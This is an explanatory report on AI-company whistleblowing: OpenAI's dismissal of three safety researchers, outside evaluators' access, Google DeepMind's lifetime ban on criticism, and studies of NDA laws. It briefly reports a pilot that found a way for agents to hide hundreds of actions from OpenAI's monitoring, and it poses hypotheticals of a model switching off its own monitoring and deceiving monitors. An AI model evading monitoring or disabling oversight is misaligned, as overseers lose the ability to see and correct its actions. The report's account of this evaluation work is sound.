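Balesni had spent the summer working on a proposal for AI companies to agree not to adopt designs that prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal first. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his version with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. So OpenAI's staff were dealing with Greenblatt both as METR's investigator and as an advocate on the subject of the leaked story.

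In September OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026) that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

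The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. They called the investigation of the July attack unprecedented and said the company wrote its internal rules as it went along. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were now holding back safety work, according to Financial Express.

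OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns, agreed with much of what the letter recommended, and declined to discuss individual cases.

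### What OpenAI and the researchers say about each case

OpenAI's public statements mostly discuss the three dismissals together. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. Most of what we know about the reasons for each dismissal comes from the researchers' accounts of what managers told them. The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing which information they had allegedly mishandled.

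Korbak says managers told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He had messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. Korbak replies that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for several months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

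OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR when it spoke to Fortune. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. These statements are compatible with Korbak's account if OpenAI objected to the use of Signal rather than to the contact with METR. OpenAI has not shown that he revealed anything secret, and he has not shown that he had permission to use Signal for this work.

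Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed throughout, and board members and executives supported his work. In a public post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual".

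Neither side has published OpenAI's authorisation or the version of the proposal that Balesni shared. Those documents could confirm that he had permission and that the proposal contained no secrets, but not what else he might have said on Signal.

Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, but IT did not. The executive's inbox remained mixed with her own in her phone's mail app. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately, and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what the company did object to.

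Records could probably settle more in Wang's case than in the other two. Her requests to IT should still exist, and mail logs might show how often she opened the executive's messages, though a phone that downloads mail automatically could inflate the count. But OpenAI presumably holds most of these records.

OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of giving The Information its story, and all three deny it. Greenblatt also denies being the source, and told the Wall Street Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. If all four are telling the truth, the leak came from someone else, though OpenAI could still have found other violations while investigating it. METR, which depends on companies trusting it with secrets, has since hired Greenblatt. This suggests that it trusts him, but doesn't prove that he was not the source.

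The disappearing messages make it harder for both OpenAI and the researcher to prove their cases, because neither can use a deleted message to show whether he revealed a secret.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Suppose the tester with the 8 in 20 result describes it to a METR evaluator and adds that she nearly missed it because the model's new design hides most of its reasoning. She has then reported a danger and disclosed a secret design in the same message. If the company dismisses her, it may be right that it would have dismissed anyone who revealed the design, and she may also be right that she would still have a job if she had kept quiet about the danger.

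In such cases, legal protection depends on what the employee said and to whom. California's SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients, so the tester's message to METR would not qualify. Korbak and Balesni also raised concerns inside OpenAI, and those reports might qualify if a court agreed that they described a specific and substantial danger. Even then, OpenAI could win by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a documented breach of its confidentiality policy would help prove that.

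Looking at how OpenAI treated other people could help test its explanation. It questioned more employees than the three it dismissed. If some of them had used Signal to discuss company business with outsiders and kept their jobs, the claim of retaliation would be much stronger. If OpenAI had dismissed people for the same conduct when they had no record of raising safety concerns, the claim would be weaker. A court could order OpenAI to produce this information, but outsiders have no way to get it.

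The timing partly supports OpenAI, because the investigation followed a news story rather than a complaint by the researchers. But the story was about the problem Korbak and Balesni had been warning about, so they were natural suspects whether or not they had done anything wrong. Safety staff who work with evaluators also have more outside contacts than most of their colleagues, so even an honest leak investigation will tend to focus on them.

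Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators now knows that OpenAI dismissed someone with a similar job, and doesn't know which conversation broke the rules. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

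### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the secrets from a document before sharing it with outside experts, and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. Aschenbrenner called his a benign brainstorming document and said he had shown it to three external researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, and it was not clear then what he or Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

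Aschenbrenner's account contains stronger signs of another motive. He attributes his dismissal to his security memo to the board. According to thezvi's summary, the company also questioned him at length before the dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. The questions about loyalty were not needed to find out who sent a document. But he was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Even if the leak was a pretext, the real reason may have been company politics rather than safety.

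The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch, also disputes the company's stated reason. But her objection was separate from the conduct OpenAI cited, so a court could examine the alleged conduct without deciding whether she was right about the launch. In Korbak's case, the alleged misconduct and the safety work may have taken place in the same chats.

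Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The earlier cases make retaliation somewhat more plausible. However, OpenAI employs thousands of people, and newspapers are far more likely to report the dismissal of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson who broke the same rule. A few well-publicised cases therefore can't show that OpenAI dismisses its critics more often than other staff. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

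### The case for confidentiality

A model's design is unusually easy to steal. Stealing a leading model's weights requires copying very large files, but an employee may be able to explain the main idea behind an architecture in a few sentences. Even a hint helps competitors, because a company that knows a technique works can skip many failed experiments. Developers spend enormous sums finding such techniques, and would have less reason to if every result soon reached their rivals.

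OpenAI also has grounds to worry about espionage. The Free Press Journal reported that, around the time of the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in the company's meeting rooms. Some of OpenAI's best-known safety critics have wanted it to guard its secrets better. Aschenbrenner warned about theft in his memo, as did William Saunders in his Senate testimony.

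Leaks can also spread dangerous designs. When The Information published its story about Astra, Pachocki worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes models more powerful but harder to oversee, an employee who leaks technical details in the hope of stopping it could lead less careful companies to copy it.

Trust between a company and its evaluators is perhaps the strongest consideration. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of an embarrassing incident. A company will be reluctant to do that again if it thinks its staff are privately deciding what else the evaluators should know. Nobody has shown that Korbak shared more than OpenAI had agreed to, but if he did, he may have made it harder for the next investigation to get good access.

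Even careful evaluators add to the risk of theft. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They also keep separate copies of their code that only the people working on a given evaluation can open. But METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

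These are good reasons for OpenAI to restrict what information leaves the company and to investigate leaks, but much weaker reasons to withhold a written explanation from the people it dismissed. The three already knew whatever secrets they had supposedly mishandled, so a private letter to each need not have revealed anything new. OpenAI may have worried that such a letter would be used against it in court, but that concern is separate from protecting its designs.

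*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI's record gives the public little reason to take its word. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". These delays show why outsiders want a source of information that the company doesn't control, though they aren't evidence of what the three researchers did.

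### Outside evaluators as a route for evidence

Evaluators are supposed to protect a company's secrets and still tell the public about the risks of its models. This is difficult because the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that facts of this kind had led to disputes and redactions.

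The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October is the most generous so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

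Anthropic has also told its employees that they should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category. A similar rule at OpenAI would have left Korbak and the company with less to disagree about, but it would not have settled everything, because architecture, the subject of the leak at OpenAI, is one of the excluded categories. If a new architecture made Anthropic's models harder to monitor, METR might see the effects in test results without being able to examine the cause.

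METR has used its access to Anthropic to publish reviews of two parts of the company's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Caution makes sense on that subject, but the requirement also means that SecureBio could publish a result like the tester's 8 in 20 only if Anthropic agreed.

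In an OpenAI pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to try to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, always with an escort and on devices that never left the building. They found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

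OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy about unrepaired flaws is sensible, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether a redaction hid instructions for an attack or a fact that would have made the company look careless. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

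The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company named METR as one of four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had endorsed in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

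Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge for themselves. The arrangement is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, though a conclusion published without its evidence is closer to a warning than to insider evidence.

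The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since employees may be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. But a company can decline for months, and if only one person observed something, there may be no other way to establish it.

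OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments.

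This last rule may matter more to an employee with a concern than any of the redactions. Suppose the engineer who noticed a model switching off its own monitoring worked at OpenAI. Her job is to make models cheaper to run, so she might well not be on the approved list. If she took her server logs to Apollo, OpenAI would find out before Apollo could discuss them with her.

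## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism in British contracts

Google DeepMind had its own dispute that month, over a term in British contracts that banned staff from criticising Google for life. Some of them didn't know the term applied to them. Two researchers who had resigned over the company's military work made the ban public. Colleagues who were worried about the risks of AI itself then asked Google to remove it.

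### How the clause became public

Sofia Liguori was a research engineer in London who used machine learning to route power through electricity grids more efficiently. Her last day at Google DeepMind was 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life" (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that she also said colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched.

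Liguori objected to Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. In April, Google had announced a deal for the Pentagon to use its AI on classified systems. Google and Amazon also hold a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that an interviewer asked her how her resignation differed from those over superintelligence. She replied that the danger was "a specific human choice" to deploy these systems without limits. In her view, attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility.

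Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left earlier in October, also over military work. On the day of Liguori's interview, he posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He told the BBC that, apart from the military work, he doubted whether Google's governance was good enough to develop superintelligence safely, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, quotes a post in which Kirsch wrote that the contracts made staff scared to speak about AI safety as well as warfare.

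After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November. The Post's reporters interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared the company's reaction, and read a contract in which the ban had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

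Those two employees wanted to be able to warn the public about AI. One said that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. But the remarks that NDTV and IBTimes UK reported don't describe any specific danger inside Google.

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause an NDA and suggests that it stops researchers from sharing what they know. This confuses the ban on criticism with the duty of confidentiality, which is separate and would remain if Google deleted the ban.

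### How much the clause silenced people

It is hard to say how much criticism the ban has prevented, and none of the reports gives the number of people who signed it. Staff who discovered it only in October can't have kept quiet because of it before then. But the publicity may have made the clause a stronger deterrent, at least while it stays in their contracts.

Some people at Google criticised the company openly while they worked there. Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, where banners read "No AI in the kill chain", and she was still employed eight months later. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal, and several criticised it in the press and on social media, according to Fortune (2026). Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that Robert O'Callahan, who left in September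 over AI risk, called the leading companies' pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible". It isn't clear whether any of these people apart from Liguori had the clause, so some may have defied it and others may never have signed it.

Staff who were afraid to speak may have worried more about losing their jobs than about breaching their contracts, and removing a contract term would do little about the fear of dismissal. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 28 US employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, and more in the days that followed. A campaign group put the total at about 50. Google said the employees had physically disrupted its offices, but according to HR NEWS, some of the dismissed workers said many of those dismissed had not entered the offices at all.

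### Google's responses

On 30 October, a Google executive replied to the internal discussion by telling staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, which included "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses".

Under the second change, new hires will be free to criticise Google after they leave, but not while they work there. The change does not help people who had already signed, who are still under the ban as employees and have to rely on the executive's promise once they leave. Google did not say in its statement whether it would amend existing contracts, and The A.V. Club reported on 5 November that Google had not updated them.

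Current staff want the clause deleted from those contracts too. As Spider's Web points out, promising not to use a term is different from deleting it. The people who run Google in ten years may not feel bound by what an executive wrote in a staff discussion in 2026. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, English courts can sometimes hold a company to such a promise if someone has relied on it. But a former employee without a short signed release would have to prove what the executive had promised, possibly in the middle of a lawsuit.

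Kirsch says that he had already raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. Google promised not to enforce it nine days after he and Liguori went public. Publicity therefore seems to have achieved more than the formal complaint. However, Google didn't say when it changed the terms for new hires, so it may have done so before the interviews, perhaps partly because of Kirsch's complaint.

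Google says that it has always encouraged open discussion of safety, that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels, and that it forbids retaliation. Spider's Web fairly points out in the company's defence that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge. Employees may misjudge a risk, or simply dislike a lawful business decision.

That is a good reason to treat their criticism with care, but a poor reason to ban it for life. Under English defamation law, a company can already sue over a false statement that causes it serious financial loss, and confidentiality agreements protect its secrets. A lifetime ban therefore mostly adds restrictions on honest opinions and on true statements that are already public.

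### What British law overrides

One employee told The Washington Post that the ban might not be enforceable, in which case "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee was partly right about enforceability, but the reports contain no evidence of Google's motive, and a lawyer may have copied a standard term.

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts and to separate agreements like the one Kirsch signed, and it covers duties of confidentiality as well as bans on criticism. The section applies even though Kirsch's clause had no exception for protected disclosures, but an employee who reads only the clause would not know that. The rest of the clause remains in force.

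A disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the failures listed in the Act. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties, and danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law, and it can be likely rather than already present. The worker can have any job and doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. The Act is much broader than California's SB 53 in these respects.

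But the worker has to disclose information. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed failures, so a bare opinion doesn't qualify.

The conditions also get stricter the further outside the company an employee discloses the information. An employee who tells her employer needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. To tell a body on an official list, which includes various regulators and members of Parliament, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that what she says is substantially true.

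The Act can protect disclosure to the press too, which none of the main protections available to employees in California does. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally she must also meet one of these conditions:

- she has already told her employer or the relevant regulator substantially the same thing;
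- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them;
- there is no relevant regulator, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can go to the press without meeting any of the three conditions, but doing so must still be reasonable.

Suppose the tester with the 8 in 20 result on biological weapons works for Google DeepMind in London, under a contract with the lifetime ban. She tells her manager, and the company releases the model without changing anything. She then gives a reporter the figure but not the prompts that produced the answers. The Act would probably protect her, because she has specific facts about a danger to people's lives, told her employer first, and left out the part that could help someone build a weapon. Neither the ban on criticism nor her confidentiality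 agreement could lawfully stop her, and if Google dismissed her, she could bring a claim to an employment tribunal. She could probably also call the release reckless, because the Act allows a disclosure to include allegations.

Suppose a colleague of hers resigns and writes in a blog post that Google DeepMind is moving too fast and that its leaders underestimate the danger. He gives no facts, because he doesn't want to reveal anything confidential. His post is therefore not a protected disclosure, so section 43J doesn't help him and the clause still forbids what he wrote. His only protection is Google's promise not to enforce it. The same is probably true of Liguori's statement that Google's push into military work made her ashamed to work there. It would also be true of most open letters and resignation posts of 2026 if the people who wrote them had signed this clause.

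This reverses the usual position of American employees, who can often give a warning but can't share the evidence behind it. Under the British clause, the law may protect employees who disclose evidence but not those who only give a warning. A researcher who avoids revealing secrets can therefore have less protection than one who gives test results to a newspaper.

Few people would feel safe relying on this. The tester would have to decide that going to the press was reasonable, and a tribunal would rule only afterwards on whether she was right. The Act also excludes any disclosure that is itself a crime. This may matter for military work, since revealing official secrets can be an offence.

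Liguori and Kirsch gave the public little it could check about that work. Liguori said she knew "for sure" that people had used Google's Gemini models in war, but she had no full list of the uses. Kirsch said Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. The text of the agreement could show whether Google has a veto. The evidence that the lifetime ban exists is much stronger, because Kirsch published his clause and reporters read another employee's contract.

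### Signing on arrival and signing on departure

OpenAI presented its ban in 2024 to people who were leaving, and threatened their vested equity if they refused, whereas Google put its ban in its hiring terms. New employees have usually seen nothing inside the company that they might want to criticise, so they give up the right before they can tell how much it matters to them. Kokotajlo could decline to sign OpenAI's exit papers, but a Google DeepMind researcher who leaves is already bound.

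Google's version may also be harder to challenge under contract law. OpenAI's departing staff could argue that they had received nothing new for signing, whereas someone who accepts a ban when she is hired gets a job in return.

The threat behind the British clause appears much weaker, however. None of the reports mentions a risk to a former employee's shares or pay. To punish someone who had left, Google would presumably have to sue and prove that the criticism had cost it money, or ask a court to order the person to stop. Either step would draw far more attention to the criticism. Liguori and Kirsch both spoke openly, and none of the reports describes legal action against them.

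The companies also backed down in different ways. OpenAI wrote to its former employees, though only some of them received a clear release. Google made its promise in an internal discussion to people who still worked there, and the reports mention no letter to those who had already left. Someone who left in 2024 and looks up her old agreement will find the ban, but no notice that Google has said it won't use it.

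## What happened when US states limited non-disclosure agreements

It is hard to measure how much criticism a ban like Google's prevents, because there is no record of what employees would have said without it. The effect of such restrictions is easier to measure in other industries. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain illegal conduct at work, while most states did not, so economists could compare what workers said about their employers before and after the change in both groups of states.

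Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their current and former employers, to study "broad" NDAs. These keep workers from sharing information about the employer in general, so the results combine the effects of confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses.

### The laws and the comparison

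California's law went furthest. From January 2019, employers could not make workers sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, either as a condition of employment or in exchange for a raise or bonus. The law named non-disparagement agreements and applied to those already signed. Illinois followed a year later with a law that covered only new agreements that an employer imposed without bargaining. New Jersey's law, from March 2019, covered only claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. All three laws protected workers from retaliation and left employers free to protect trade secrets.

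Sockin and colleagues compared industries to estimate the effect of the NDA laws. Comparing California's reviews before and after January 2019 would not have isolated that effect, because the three states also passed other workplace laws and raised their minimum wages around that time. In survey data from 2017, 70% of workers in finance and insurance had an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. If NDAs were reducing criticism, ratings should have fallen further in finance and insurance than in construction once the law changed.

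If the average rating in California fell by 0.06 stars in finance and rose by 0.04 in construction, finance would have lost 0.10 stars relative to construction. If finance also lost 0.02 stars relative to construction in states that didn't change their laws, the method would attribute the remaining 0.08 to the NDA law. These figures are invented, but the study's results imply an effect of about 0.08 for these two industries. The study compared 15 industries, using about 3.7 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021.

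### What workers said after the laws changed

In an industry with a roughly average share of workers under NDAs (60%), workers' ratings of their employers fell by 0.16 stars out of five, or 4.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Workers wrote about 8% more in the section on a job's drawbacks, but no more in the section on its good points.

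Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%. They were rare to begin with, so this amounts to about four more in every 1,000 reviews.

Workers also became more willing to disclose their job titles. Glassdoor doesn't publish reviewers' names, but it asks for their job titles, and about 16% of people who gave three stars or fewer left theirs out. The laws reduced that share by about 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 5. Job seekers find a complaint more useful when they know what job the reviewer did. A warning from an AI company employee likewise carries more weight if readers know that the person worked on the model in question.

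Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) have since published the study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The final figures are slightly larger, with ratings down by about 6% and mentions of harassment up by 24%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. The institute also reports that ratings fell mainly at firms that already had low ratings, whereas the 2022 draft found more negative reviews at firms with above-average ratings. Because the two versions differ on this point, the study is better evidence that NDAs suppress criticism in general than that they mostly protect the worst employers.

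### What could undermine the result

Only three states changed their laws, so the result could be partly due to chance. To test this, the economists chose three states at random 500 times and treated them as if they had passed the laws. In 5% of these trials, ratings appeared to fall by more than in the real comparison. That is reasonably strong evidence of an effect, though weaker than one would infer from the standard error. The drop was clear in California and Illinois but statistically insignificant in New Jersey, which had the narrowest law. This is roughly what one would expect if the laws were responsible.

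The pandemic is harder to rule out. Illinois's law took effect in January 2020, a few weeks before Covid-19 disrupted most workplaces. The method accounts for changes that affected one industry nationwide or all industries in one state. It can't fully account for the possibility that the pandemic changed office work relative to restaurant work differently in California than elsewhere.

The laws also came during the #MeToo movement, when many people were talking publicly about harassment for the first time. Ratings dipped in the affected industries after the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, but recovered before the laws took effect. News coverage of NDAs could account for 20–30% of the later changes, so some workers may have spoken up because they had read about NDAs, whether or not they knew what the new law said.

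Sockin and colleagues can't tell when the events behind a bad review took place, so in principle workplaces might have got worse. They think this is unlikely, because an employer that can no longer hide misconduct has less reason to allow it. Their argument is persuasive, and the result for job titles supports it, because worse workplaces would explain more complaints but wouldn't obviously explain why reviewers hid their job titles less often.

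### Complaints to officials, news stories and side effects

Complaining to a government agency is a more serious step than posting an anonymous review, and a closer parallel to reporting a dangerous model. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency for employment discrimination rose by 26% after the laws. Workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change, and the pandemic had given workers many more safety problems to report. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, studied inspections at individual workplaces and did find a significant increase in those prompted by whistleblowers.

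Firms in states that weakened NDAs also received more news coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and its tone became more negative, according to *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025). Share prices reacted more strongly to the articles, which suggests that investors were learning something new. The increase in coverage came mostly at large, prominent firms, so this may be the result that applies most directly to OpenAI and Google.

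Early evidence suggests that employers also fixed some of the problems. In the first draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that firms filled vacancies faster. But while an employer usually knows how to make a warehouse safer, an AI company may not know how to fix a model that deceives the people monitoring it.

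Some employers seem to have responded by avoiding the people most likely to complain. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, examined more than 50,000 US start-ups and found that hiring of women fell by about 8% after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. The fall was largest for junior women and at small or male-dominated firms. However, the same firms also promoted more women. An AI company that expected its safety researchers to go public might likewise hire fewer of them, which would go further than the exclusion from meetings that Joshua Achiam predicted.

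Pay may also change. *Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) finds that companies with a history of misconduct may lower wages when whistleblower protection gets stronger, largely because of secrecy terms such as NDAs. One possible reason, which Sockin and colleagues raise, is that some workers' pay includes compensation for keeping quiet. An employer has less reason to pay for silence it can't enforce.

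These studies probably rely on many of the same state laws, so they are not fully independent of one another. Anything else that happened in those states at the time could have biased the results of several studies.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

More speech from employees helps the public only if employees know things that others would miss. The best-known evidence on this is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which identified who exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004.

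A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the fraud cases, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%. A later version, covering 216 cases, put employees' share at 17%, just ahead of investors betting on a fall in the share price, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. Employees were the largest single source, but others exposed more than four in five of the frauds.

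This is far below Luskin's figure of roughly 70%, but hers is a share of the money the government recovered, while Dyck and colleagues counted frauds at large companies. Their sample leaves out frauds that nobody exposed, so it can't show how many frauds employees knew about and kept to themselves.

Listed companies must publish accounts, so an outside analyst can detect signs of fraud when the figures don't add up. Outsiders have nothing similar to check for an unreleased AI model. Employees may therefore detect a larger share of AI dangers than of frauds, but this is an inference from who has access, and no comparable count of AI dangers exists to test it.

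People whose job was to find fraud exposed only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors and company boards, and slightly more than half afterwards. Outside evaluators such as METR might make a similar difference in AI if they had dependable access.

Dyck and colleagues report that money helps explain why employees came forward. Rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. This is some evidence against Sunny Gandhi's worry that too many people would misuse whistleblower protections, although a reward for information that proves correct creates different incentives from protection against being fired.

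Rewards may also prevent fraud. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the whistleblower provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the SEC's awards, made corporate financial fraud 12–22% less likely, depending on the method. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers protection without rewards. The estimate doesn't show what that would achieve, because the SEC both pays awards and enforces a ban on retaliation.

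It is harder to tell how much the SEC has increased reporting by acting against restrictive contracts under Rule 21F-17. Tips from the public have helped the SEC and two other agencies return billions of dollars to the US Treasury since 2019, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. But that total includes money from tips by people who had never signed a restrictive contract.

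### What carries over to AI companies

Legal restrictions keep people quiet even when they could speak anonymously, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. Sockin and colleagues expected Glassdoor's anonymity to weaken any effect, but they still found one. They also found no clear difference between current and former employees, or between large and small firms, which makes it a little more likely that AI staff would respond the same way.

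However, the state laws protected people who disclosed illegal conduct, and many of the dangers in AI involve no illegal conduct. California's law had been in force for more than five years when Vox published OpenAI's exit agreement, but it did not clearly apply to promises people made on leaving, and it covered only unlawful acts in the workplace. It would have given little protection to the tester with the 8 in 20 result, since the result might be a trade secret and the release might be legal.

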